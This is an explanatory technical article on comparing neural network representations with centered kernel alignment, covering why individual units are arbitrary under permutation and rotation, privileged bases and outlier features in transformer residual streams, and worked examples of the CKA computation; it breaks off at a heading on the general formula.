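# Comparing learned representations: centered kernel alignment and the meaning of individual coordinates

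## What is being compared when two networks are compared inside?

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a score between 0 and 1 for how similar two neural networks are internally when both process the same inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for this purpose because the measures then in use failed to match up the layers of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. CKA and its many alternatives exist because the numbers inside a network have no labels, so two networks can hold the same information in lists that look nothing alike.

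A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and sends the resulting list to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights to make the last list useful, for instance so that the right category for a photograph gets the highest score. Nobody specifies what the numbers produced by the layers in between should represent.

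### A layer as a table of numbers

To look at one of those in-between lists, a researcher feeds the network a fixed set of inputs and writes down what the layer produces for each. The result is the activation matrix X, also called the layer's representation. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) give it one row per input and one column per unit. Here is a made-up layer with two units and four photographs:

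| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 5 | 0 |
| dog | 10 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 5 |
| truck | 0 | 10 |

A *unit* (or neuron) is a column, so unit 1 is the list 5, 10, 0, 0. Its value for a given input is a *coordinate*. For example, the cat's first coordinate is 5. The word comes from a spatial picture in which every unit is an axis and every input is a point, so the cat is at (5, 0). Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) use this picture for brains in *Representational geometry*, and it applies unchanged to networks.

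A *direction* is any weighted combination of units. With weights 0.6 and 0.8, the cat gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3, and the dog, the car and the truck get 6, 4 and 8. A single unit is a direction with one weight equal to 1 and the rest 0. A *basis* is the smallest set of directions needed to identify every point, which is two in this layer. The *native basis* is the one in which the network stores its numbers, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1).

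An analyst can describe the same four points along other axes, and the three changes of axes below appear often in the literature.

| Input | Original | Columns swapped | Rotated | Sheared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (5, 0) | (0, 5) | (3, −4) | (5, 5) |
| dog | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (6, −8) | (10, 10) |
| car | (0, 5) | (5, 0) | (4, 3) | (0, 5) |
| truck | (0, 10) | (10, 0) | (8, 6) | (0, 10) |

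Swapping columns is a *permutation*. It moves unit 1 to second place and changes nothing else.

The *rotation* uses (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) as its new axes. It replaces X by XQ, where Q is a matrix whose product with its own transpose is the identity. It preserves all distances and angles, so cat and dog are 5 apart before and after, but it changes the columns. In the original, unit 1 is zero for both vehicles and unit 2 is zero for both animals, while the rotated version has no zeros. Changes of this form are called orthogonal transformations, and they include mirror images and permutations.

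The last column shows an *invertible linear transformation*, XA, which here replaces the second number with the sum of both. Subtracting the first number from that sum recovers the original, so no information is lost, but the distances change. The cat's nearest neighbour was the dog, at distance 5. After the transformation it is the car, at distance 5, and the dog is 7.1 away.

### Why unit 17 has no counterpart

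Suppose unit 17 in some layer responds to dog faces, and someone wants to know whether a second network, trained separately on the same photographs, has learned the same thing. Looking up unit 17 in the second network is useless, for a reason that is visible in the formula for a hidden layer and the weighted sum that follows it:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

Here x is the input, w_j and b_j are the incoming weights and the offset of unit j, σ is the nonlinear function, and a_j holds the outgoing weights. The order of the terms doesn't change a sum, so if units 17 and 60 trade places and take all their weights with them, the network computes exactly what it did before. If the outgoing weights in the toy layer are 2 and −1, the cat yields 2 × 5 − 1 × 0 = 10 before the swap and −1 × 0 + 2 × 5 = 10 after it. This property, called *permutation symmetry*, holds whenever all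 units in the layer share the same nonlinear function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) traces it to Hecht-Nielsen's work of 1990.

*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that the number of equivalent orderings of units in a plain multi-layer network is at least the product of the factorials of its layer widths. For a single layer of 96 units, that is about 10¹⁵⁰.

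Which of these orderings a training run ends up with depends on chance. Before training, the software draws every weight at random, normally from the same distribution for all units in a layer. Units 17 and 60 therefore differ at first only by chance, and training builds on those small differences. With a new draw, the dog-face unit may end up at position 60, its function may be spread over several units, or no such unit may form. This argument does not apply to a network and its fine-tuned copy. The copy starts from the original network's weights, so it is at least sensible to compare unit 17 before and after fine-tuning.

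Units also lack a fixed scale. The common nonlinear function ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones does not change the network's output. Zhao and colleagues list this example alongside permutation.

The final layer of a classifier doesn't have this problem, because its third column is the score for the third category in every network that uses the same list of categories. Two networks' outputs can therefore be compared column by column. Klabunde and colleagues point out that a measure that ignores column order would be unsuitable here, since it could treat two networks as equivalent when each is fully certain of a different answer. But two networks can produce similar outputs from dissimilar internal representations, so comparing outputs is not enough to compare the networks inside.

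### The residual stream

Much of the recent work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, and usually compares their *residual streams*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a running vector, one for each position in the text, that starts as the embedding of a word fragment. Each layer reads from the vector through a linear map and adds its output back in. If the vector is (5, 0) and the next two layers add (−1, 2) and (0, 3), it becomes (4, 5). The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Researchers also call these dimensions units, although no nonlinear function acts on each one inside the stream. Elhage and colleagues argued that, for this reason, one could rotate the whole stream, together with the matrices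 that read from and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour.

### What people hope to learn

The oldest reason to compare networks internally is to find out whether separately trained models arrive at the same solution. Equal accuracy doesn't settle this, because two networks can reach it with the same features or with quite different ones. The best-known claim in this area is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that representations converge as models grow more capable, even between models of images and models of text. A rival "Aristotelian" version accepts convergence only for local neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs lie closest to one another. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the evidence against global convergence can result from how the Aristotelian version's proponents calibrated their scores,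 and they regard the matter as open. Whether models are found to converge therefore depends partly on how similarity is measured.

A second use is to find which layers correspond when two models have different depths. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 openly available language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They took 2,048 texts from the web and, for each text at each layer, found the ten other texts with the most similar activations. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B had seven of these ten texts in common. Two random sets of ten texts would share about 0.05 on average. At layer 30 of the Llama model, the ten texts were all different from those at layer 10, and six of them matched those at layer 40 of the Gemma model.

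The agreement may rest on a shallow feature, since many of the neighbouring texts in the earlier pair of layers ended with an invitation to follow somebody on Twitter. But Wolfram and Schein found no such common feature for the later pair, and a shallow feature would not explain why it appears at the same relative depth in two companies' models and disappears afterwards. In every pair of models they tested, layers at similar relative depths resembled each other more than layers at different depths did.

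Comparison can also show what fine-tuning changed. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) uses CKA to compare a language model, layer by layer, with copies of it fine-tuned for translation. The early layers stay almost perfectly aligned with the original. Copies tuned for different languages still often score above 0.95 against each other on the source side at layer 36, but some score below 0.20 on the target side. If the scores are sound, the copies drifted apart mostly in how they handle the language they translate into. Such scores need to be read with some care, because a layer that had only rotated would still score 1. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless treats a CKA of 1 as a sign that fine-tuning left a layer unchanged.

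Neuroscientists also compare networks with recordings of neural activity to see which model best captures a perceptual or cognitive process. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses such comparisons to test the Platonic hypothesis. If better models approach a shared representation of reality that brains also have, then larger models and models trained on a broader set of tasks should match brain data better. However, *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, a review of the field by Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), cites work in which object-recognition models with higher performance often agreed less with human judgments of similarity.

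### Two ways around the missing labels

Neuroscience met the labelling problem before machine learning did, and in a worse form. A model has units, while a brain scan has voxels, small cubes of tissue that each contain a great many neurons, and no one can say which unit belongs with which voxel. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed to skip the matching altogether. Their method takes each system separately and records how different its responses are to every pair of stimuli. For the toy layer, with ordinary straight-line distance, that gives:

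| | cat | dog | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 5 | 7.1 | 11.2 |
| dog | 5 | 0 | 11.2 | 14.1 |
| car | 7.1 | 11.2 | 0 | 5 |
| truck | 11.2 | 14.1 | 5 | 0 |

Four stimuli give a four-by-four table of distances whether the system has two units or two million voxels, so an analyst can correlate one system's table with another's. Many studies replace straight-line distance with 1 minus the correlation between two response patterns. As the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit explains, this measure is 0 for perfectly correlated patterns, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for exact opposites. Muttenthaler and colleagues trace the idea of comparing similarities instead of raw responses to psychological work by Shepard and Chipman in 1970. CKA belongs to this family because it also compares tables of similarities between examples.

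In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tried instead to recover the missing correspondence between units. They trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starts, which reached between 58.6 and 58.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then correlated every unit of one network with every unit in the same layer of another and looked for the reordering that best aligned the two. Correlation suits this because it ignores the scale of a unit. In the first layer, the best-matched units correlated almost perfectly, while the worst-matched had no partner with a correlation above roughly 0.3. Some features appeared in every network and others in only one. Groups of units in two networks often spanned the same small subspace but used different axes within it.

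Comparing tables of distances tests whether two spaces have the same *geometry*, meaning the same arrangement of points. Unit matching tests whether their individual *axes* agree. The toy layer and its rotated version have identical distance tables, but reordering the columns of one cannot produce the other. The version with swapped columns passes both tests. Agreement on axes, values included, guarantees agreement on geometry, but the reverse does not hold. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, describe the choice as one between the hypotheses that "tuning matters" and that "geometry is all you need". Tuning is the neuroscientist's word for what a single neuron responds to.

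De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, distinguish two senses in which an axis can carry meaning. It may recur in independently trained networks, which one can check without knowing what the axis represents. Or it may line up with a property a person can name, such as sentiment or grammatical number, which one can check only with a separate measurement of that property. If the axes are arbitrary, inspecting single neurons reveals nothing that inspecting random directions could not. If they are not arbitrary, every measure that ignores rotation, including CKA, misses part of what two networks have in common.

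## When does a single coordinate mean nothing?

A coordinate means nothing on its own if the network could have different values there and still compute the same function. Reordering the units is a mild case, since each unit's column of activations only changes position. A rotation replaces each column with a mixture of columns, and in some parts of a network this also leaves the function unchanged.

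### Rotating a layer without changing the output

Suppose a layer has the representation X, and the next layer forms its weighted sums with a weight matrix W, so that it receives XW. Now replace X by XQ, where Q is a rotation, and W by QᵀW. Because QQᵀ is the identity,

$$(XQ)(Q^\top W) = X(QQ^\top)W = XW.$$

The next layer receives the same numbers as before, and so does everything after it.

If the layer computed X linearly from earlier activations Z, as X = ZV, then replacing the weights V with VQ produces the rotated activations XQ directly. The rotated network needs no extra step or extra weights, and nothing in its behaviour reveals the rotation. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) start from this two-layer linear case in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* and point out that a single neuron in such a network could represent any feature.

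Four inputs are enough to show how the coordinates change when the axes are rotated by 45 degrees. The new axes below are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71).

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | New unit 1 | New unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| B | −2 | 0 | −1.41 | 1.41 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| D | 0 | −1 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

If the next layer weights the old units by 3 and 1, it receives 6, −6, 1 and −1. It receives the same four numbers if it weights the new units by the rotated weights, 2.83 and −1.41. Any rotation also preserves the distances.

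The rotation does change the columns. Old unit 1 separated A from B and ignored the other two inputs, while both new units respond to all four. Each new unit has an absolute correlation of 0.89 with old unit 1 and 0.45 with old unit 2. The two old units were uncorrelated, but the new ones have an absolute correlation of 0.6 with each other. The new units are correlated because old unit 1 varied more than old unit 2, and the rotation put some of that larger variation into both columns. So even the correlation between two units depends on the choice of axes.

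In two dimensions, a rotated unit still resembles one of the original units fairly well, but in a wide layer it doesn't. With 1,000 uncorrelated units of equal spread, a random rotation gives each new unit a correlation of about 0.03 with a typical old unit and only about 0.1 with its best match. A unit-by-unit comparison of these two networks would therefore show almost no similarity, although they compute the same function.

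The rotation destroys no information. The direction that separates A from B is still there, with weights of 0.71 and −0.71 on the new units, but it no longer lies along an axis. The layer therefore distinguishes A from B in both versions, but unit 1 does so only in the first. In a purely linear part of a network, any invertible matrix can replace Q if its inverse is absorbed into the next weights, which makes distances as arbitrary as coordinates.

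### What a nonlinear function fixes

Most layers apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, so the second half of the argument fails. For example, ReLU turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0), and the rotation above then gives (0.71, −0.71). In the opposite order, the rotation gives (0, −1.41) and ReLU turns that into (0, 0), from which later weights cannot recover the original point. An earlier layer therefore cannot absorb the rotation when ReLU comes between them.

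Rotating the numbers after ReLU and adjusting the next weights to match still leaves the output unchanged. But no layer of ReLU units could have produced the rotated numbers, because some of them are negative. The units themselves can only be reordered and, with ReLU, rescaled by positive factors as described earlier. This applies to the hidden units in a transformer's MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks, which expand the residual vector into a longer list, apply a nonlinear function to each entry and project the result back.

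Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give a geometric reason why the axes are fixed in this case. A ReLU unit puts a bend in the network's response at the inputs where its incoming sum is zero. The unit's output is flat on one side of the bend and rises on the other. A linear change of axes can't create or remove a bend. So if two networks agree up to a linear map both before and after the nonlinear function, that map must carry the bends of one network onto those of the other, and their units match one to one, up to order and scale. For softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, curvature takes the place of the bend, and the units match up to order alone.

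Their theorem covers only units that the task "uses". A ReLU unit counts as used if its incoming sum crosses zero somewhere in the data and its outgoing weights aren't all zero. A unit that is positive for every input behaves like a linear one, so its axis is again arbitrary. The share of matched axes is at least the number of units the task requires divided by the width of the layer. If a task required 300 of 512 units, at least 300 axes, or about 59 percent, would match. The theorem assumes linear agreement at two adjacent layers, which is a strong assumption that trained networks meet approximately at best. Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version that tolerates errors. Both versions assume that the networks agree and explain why a nonlinear layer's axes can then matter.

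Brown and colleagues tested this on a small trained image classifier with 92 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. They applied a random rotation to the first layer just before its nonlinear function, froze that layer, and retrained all the later ones. They then went on to rotate and freeze the second layer, the third and so on. Even with the retraining, the error rose about as much as it did when they filled the frozen layers with random weights. Rotating just one layer at a time also raised the error, more so deeper in the network.

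This is good evidence that the features in those layers had adapted to the axes on which the nonlinear function acts, but it doesn't show that only one set of axes would have worked. If Brown and colleagues had inserted the rotation before training, the weights in front of it could have compensated from the start. In the same paper, networks with different random starts did not arrive at a common set of axes.

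Many researchers also think the nonlinear function is why single neurons are ever interpretable. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) calls this explanation anecdotal and gives a more formal argument for it. But a fixed axis is not necessarily interpretable, because a unit whose axis matters to the computation may still respond to several things with no connection a person can see.

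### The early dispute over random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) argued in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that individual units are not special. Researchers at the time usually interpreted a unit by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for what they had in common. Szegedy and colleagues did this for units and then for random directions, using images that the networks had not seen in training.

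On handwritten digits, one unit picked out images with a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction picked out images with a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs, random directions gave rows of pictures as coherent as those from single units. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole, and that individual units are no better for inspection than random directions.

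The test was lenient because the researchers judged by eye whether the pictures in a row belonged together, and they looked only at the extreme end of each direction. If a layer places similar images close together, the images furthest out along almost any direction are likely to be neighbours, and so to look alike. The paper acknowledges that such an analysis does not explain how the representation behaves on the rest of its inputs.

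Four years later, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced visual inspection with a count in *Network Dissection*. They used images in which people had marked the regions that show particular objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes or colours, 1,197 concepts in all. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at 0.5 percent of image locations, and compared the area made up of those locations with the marked regions. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the shared area was more than 4 percent of the combined area. A layer's score was the number of different concepts for which it had a detector.

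They applied this to the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, which has 256 units. The number of distinct detectors fell steadily as the rotation grew, and a full random rotation reduced it by 80 percent. Since the rest of the network can undo the rotation, both versions carry the same information and support the same accuracy. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the extended account of this work, repeated the full rotation on two further AlexNets, one trained on places and one on objects, and found a marked drop in both.

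The 4 percent threshold is low, and the method can only find concepts on the list. Human raters accepted 71 percent of its labels for the interpretable units in that layer, against 91 percent for labels written by people. But these weaknesses affect the original and rotated layers alike, so they can hardly explain the 80 percent difference. The two papers also measured different things. The top images for a random direction may look coherent to a person even if the direction as a whole doesn't track any concept closely enough to count as a detector. Bau and colleagues have the stronger evidence on the narrower question of whether AlexNet's own axes line up with nameable concepts better than random axes do. Their result also fits the argument about nonlinear functions, because AlexNet applies ReLU to these units.

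### Rotating the whole residual stream

No nonlinear function acts on the individual coordinates of the residual stream, so we can rotate the stream as a whole. If the matrix through which a block (attention or MLP) reads the stream undoes the rotation, the nonlinear part of the block receives exactly the same numbers as before.

The same rotation Q has to apply throughout the residual stream, because each block adds its output to the stream. If x is the current vector and a block adds Δ, then (x + Δ)Q = xQ + ΔQ, so the block's output must be rotated by the same Q as x. A change of axes at one point therefore has to extend back to the embedding and forward to the final read-out.

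There is one more operation between the blocks. Transformers normalise the stream before each block reads it, and many recent models do so with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its length, up to a constant. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, use the fact that this operation commutes with rotation:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(XQ)\,Q^\top = \text{RMSNorm}(X).$$

For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, so normalising it gives (0.6, 0.8). Rotating the original vector by 45 degrees gives (4.95, 0.71), which still has length 5 and normalises to (0.99, 0.14). This is the same vector as (0.6, 0.8) in the old axes. A stretch or a shear would change the length, so the normalised results would no longer match. The symmetry of the stream in a normalised transformer therefore consists of rotations, whereas linear reading and writing alone would permit any invertible transformation.

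Under the theorem, the embedding matrix becomes W_embd Q. In every block, the input weights become QᵀW_in, the output weights become W_out Q, and the output offsets are also rotated by Q. The read-out matrix becomes QᵀW_head, and all other offsets stay the same. In the new network, the stream is rotated after the embedding and after each addition, but the values inside each block and the final predictions are the same as in the original.

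Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which depends on the axes in two ways. Ashkboos and colleagues write it as

$$\text{LayerNorm}(X) = \text{RMSNorm}(XM)\,\text{diag}(\alpha)\sqrt{D} + \mathbf{1}\beta^\top, \qquad M = I - \tfrac{1}{D}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

where D is the width of the stream. The matrix M subtracts from each vector the mean of its own coordinates, so (3, 4) becomes (−0.5, 0.5). This removes the part of the vector that lies along (1, 1, …, 1), and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it thereby singles out the all-ones direction. The learned gains α then multiply each coordinate by a factor of its own, which stretches the space along the native axes. (The offsets β are harmless, since the next block can absorb them.)

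Both steps are matrix multiplications, however, so we can move them into neighbouring weights. A gain of 2 followed by a weight of 3 is equivalent to a single weight of 6, so we can multiply the gains into the matrix applied next. We can also build the mean subtraction into the embedding and every output matrix, so that each contribution to the stream already has zero mean. Only RMSNorm without gains then remains between the blocks. The network still computes the same function, and we can now rotate it.

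Ashkboos and colleagues use this symmetry to shrink models. They choose the rotation that lines up the axes with the directions in which the activations vary most, then delete the axes with the least variation. OPT-66B, a language model from Meta, kept 99 percent of its performance on their test tasks after losing a quarter of its parameters this way. The best axes differed from block to block, but the original architecture allows only one rotation, shared by all blocks. To give each block its own rotation, they had to add a matrix to the path that carries the stream past the block.

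### Axes that stand out anyway

Tim Dettmers had reported that in large transformers a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. This is unexpected if any rotation of the stream works equally well, because no coordinate should then stand out. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why these outliers lie along single axes. A feature that points in a random direction of a stream with 1,280 dimensions contributes only about 1/√1280 of its size, or 3 percent, to a typical coordinate, so large features should spread out over all the axes.

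They counted the coordinates in their own 200-million-parameter model that exceeded 6 in absolute value anywhere in a batch of 128 text sequences. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. The basis was therefore *privileged*, meaning its axes differed systematically from randomly rotated ones.

A threshold of 6 is somewhat arbitrary, so they also looked for a measure without one and settled on kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a set of numbers are. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) gives the formula for one layer and one position in the text, with x_d as the coordinates and μ as their mean:

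$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}_d[(x_d-\mu)^4]}{\big(\mathbb{E}_d[(x_d-\mu)^2]\big)^2}$$

The fourth power in kurtosis gives large deviations heavy weight. If half of a hundred coordinates are 1 and the other half are −1, the kurtosis is 1. If 99 are 0 and one is 10, the kurtosis is 98. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) applies kurtosis to the typical magnitudes of the neurons in a layer. Its measure ranges from 1 to the number of neurons, reaching the maximum when a single neuron dominates.

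Without a privileged basis, the expected kurtosis is 3. One can draw a random direction in many dimensions by drawing each coordinate from a normal distribution and then fixing the length. If every feature points in such a direction, the activation vector is a sum of normally distributed contributions, so its coordinates are also normally distributed and have a kurtosis of 3. The model's values were far above 3, but fell almost exactly to 3 after a fixed random rotation of the same activations. Elhage and colleagues note that a kurtosis above 3 shows there is a privileged basis, but a value of 3 does not rule one out, since the features themselves might happen to be normally distributed.

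LayerNorm was the most obvious possible cause, so they then trained a model with a form of RMSNorm that has a single gain for the whole vector and therefore works the same way in any rotated axes. The model performed as well as the original, and its tails were, if anything, heavier. Another possible cause was limited numerical precision, which might make it useful to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating the trained model's weights changed its loss of about 3.02 by less than the difference between two random starts.

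In the most informative experiment, the researchers built the rotation into training. One model had a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and all the blocks, so the stream and the blocks' weights used different axes. A second model had a separate rotation for every read from the stream and every write to it. Both trained as well as the ordinary model, and in both the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3. When the researchers measured the activations in the blocks' axes, the heavy tails reappeared in the first model but were almost absent in the second, apart from small tails in the early layers.

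So the outliers follow the axes in which the weights are stored, and they grow large only when many layers share those axes. The model performs just as well without them. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, causes the outliers, because it was the strongest remaining operation that treats coordinates separately. They did not claim to have proved this.

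### How an optimizer can prefer some axes

The optimizer is Adam, which has long been the standard choice for language models. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, the list of numbers describing how the loss responds to each weight. Adam also keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides that weight's step by the square root of the average.

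With Adam, the path a model takes in training depends on the axes used to write down its weights, as the first step shows. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Each running average contains only one value so far, so Adam divides 3 by 3 and 1 by 1 and steps along (1, 1). In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (2.83, −1.41), and Adam steps along (1, −1). In the original axes, that step is (1.41, 0), which changes only the first weight. Gradient descent would have moved along (3, 1) in either case.

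Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces this to the squaring. Squaring each number and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first, but reordering the numbers or flipping their signs does not interfere with the squaring. Adam therefore preserves the network's permutation symmetry but not its rotational symmetry. The same is true of the widely used optimizers RMSProp and Lion. Rotational symmetry is preserved by gradient descent with momentum, a variant of Adam with one common average for all weights, and Muon, a newer method that works on whole weight matrices.

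Singh demonstrated the effect inside attention heads, where the model's behaviour depends on two weight matrices only through their product, so rotating both together leaves that behaviour unchanged. He started pairs of transformers that differed only by such a rotation. Under gradient descent, the two models remained equivalent. Under Adam, they separated at the first step, by four orders of magnitude more than two copies that differed by a tiny random perturbation, and by the end of training their weight products differed by 56 percent. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) reports a similar effect in a much simpler case. Small rotations of the data left a linear classifier trained with an adaptive method further from the ideal boundary than one trained with gradient descent, at almost every angle.

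These results establish that Adam's behavior depends on the axes, but showing that Adam produces outliers in the residual stream requires training the same language model with and without it. One such comparison used a model with 12 million parameters, trained on synthetic children's stories. With Adam, the model's kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the normal value. With gradient descent plus momentum, it stayed at the normal value, although training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is the most direct evidence that Adam causes the outliers, and it is strong evidence for small models. Training this slowly would be difficult at the scale of current language models. It also remains unclear how treating the axes unequally leads features to concentrate along them.

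Architecture also matters. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) describes a modified transformer whose kurtosis stayed orders of magnitude below that of a Llama-style baseline over 420 billion tokens of text. Outliers cause problems in low-precision arithmetic, so engineers have a reason to remove them that is unrelated to interpretability.

The standard optimizer may also be changing. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) shows that several recent methods, including Muon, amount in simplified form to an Adam-like step in rotated axes, with the rotation derived from the gradient. The paper extends this idea into its own method and connects that method's success to the rotational symmetry of the residual stream. In its tests on models with up to 8 billion active parameters, AdamW, the usual form of Adam, needed 1.3 to 1.35 times as much training as the new method. If Adam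 is the main cause of privileged axes, those axes should be weaker in models trained with methods that respect rotational symmetry. Mixed recipes would complicate such a test, because Muon commonly trains only the inner layers, while an Adam-style rule trains the embedding and the read-out.

### Special directions that are not coordinates

A network may have a privileged basis without needing that particular one. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained small 12-layer language models with a fixed rotation inserted partway through the stream. The models reached the same quality across 25 runs with 13 different rotations. He also chose a random set of axes before training and added a term to the training objective that made the middle layers adopt them, again without a loss in quality. Oskin averages only over runs that converged, and a fair number did not, including four of the nine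 with no intervention. With that reservation, his results agree with those of Elhage and colleagues that the middle of the network needs some set of axes, but it hardly matters which.

A privileged axis in one model does not have to recur in another. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes the residual streams of separately trained small transformers as, to a first approximation, random rotations of one another. De Varda and colleagues, however, find small but consistent agreement between the axes of different models.

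One kind of direction in the stream does have a fixed role. To predict the next word fragment, the model compares the final vector with one read-out direction for each entry in its vocabulary. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, examined 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and found their activations organised around the read-out direction of the fragment that the model is about to predict. He proposes to call this direction privileged. It is privileged in a different sense from an outlier coordinate, because rotating the stream and the read-out matrix together changes all the direction's coordinates but not its role. A researcher can find the direction from the read-out weights, but a coordinate's index gives no information about it.

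## How does centered kernel alignment work?

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) computes the similarity between every pair of examples in each of two layers, then measures how well the two sets of similarities agree. Rotating a layer's representation doesn't change these similarities, so it doesn't change the CKA score. Both networks must process the same inputs in the same order, but the layers can have different widths.

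### Building the score

We can compute a score by hand using the four inputs from the rotation example. X is the original layer, and Y is the same layer with unit 2's values doubled.

| Input | X | X rotated by 45 degrees | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (1.41, −1.41) | (2, 0) |
| B | (−2, 0) | (−1.41, 1.41) | (−2, 0) |
| C | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 2) |
| D | (0, −1) | (−0.71, −0.71) | (0, −2) |

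We first *center* the columns by subtracting each unit's average over the inputs. The averages here are already zero, but in real layers they often aren't, and a shared offset can then dominate the score. Suppose one layer has a single unit with the values 11, 9, 10 and 10, and another has a single unit with the values 10, 10, 11 and 9. The first unit separates only inputs A and B, and the second separates only C and D. This pair would score 0.99 without centering, but scores 0 with it.

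Next we form the *Gram matrix* of each layer, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Each entry is the inner product of two examples, found by multiplying their coordinates pairwise and adding the results. A with itself gives 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4, A with B gives −4, and A with C gives 0.

$$XX^\top=\begin{pmatrix}4&-4&0&0\\-4&4&0&0\\0&0&1&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad YY^\top=\begin{pmatrix}4&-4&0&0\\-4&4&0&0\\0&0&4&-4\\0&0&-4&4\end{pmatrix}$$

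We then take the inner product of the two matrices by multiplying matching entries and adding them up. The upper left block contributes 4 × 16 = 64 and the lower right block contributes 4 × 4 = 16, so the total is 80. The total is large when pairs of examples that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other.

But it also grows with the sheer size of the activations, so the last step is to divide by the length of each matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The squares add up to 68 for X and to 128 for Y:

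$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{80}{\sqrt{68}\,\sqrt{128}}\approx 0.86$$

CKA is the cosine of the angle between two layers' Gram matrices, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers. Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change its Gram matrix, so a layer and its rotated copy score exactly 1. For two layers with a single unit each, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation between the units, so a correlation of 0.9 gives a score of 0.81.

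### Similar examples and similar features

We can reach the same 80 by comparing units instead of examples. Kornblith and colleagues base their account of CKA on this identity, which holds because the trace of a product stays the same when the last factor moves to the front:

$$\operatorname{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)=\operatorname{tr}(Y^\top XX^\top Y)=\|Y^\top X\|_F^2$$

The left side is the inner product of the two Gram matrices. On the right, YᵀX is a table with one row per unit of Y and one column per unit of X. Each entry is the inner product of two units over all the inputs, which is their covariance times n − 1. The double bars with the F mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example, unit 1 with unit 1 gives 8, unit 2 with unit 2 gives 4, and the mixed pairs give 0, so the sum of squares is 64 + 16 = 80.

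CKA therefore compares every unit of one layer with every unit of the other, so no one has to decide which units belong together. If we compare X with its rotated copy this way, the four entries are 5.66, −5.66, 1.41 and 1.41. The rotation spreads the covariance over more pairs of units, but the squares still add up to 68, as they do for X with itself.

The identity also shows why the score can't be negative, since a sum of squares can't be. And it saves work. For 10,000 images and two layers of 512 units, each Gram matrix has 100 million entries, while the table of unit pairs has about 262,000. With many inputs and narrow layers, it is much cheaper to compute

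$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

### The general formula

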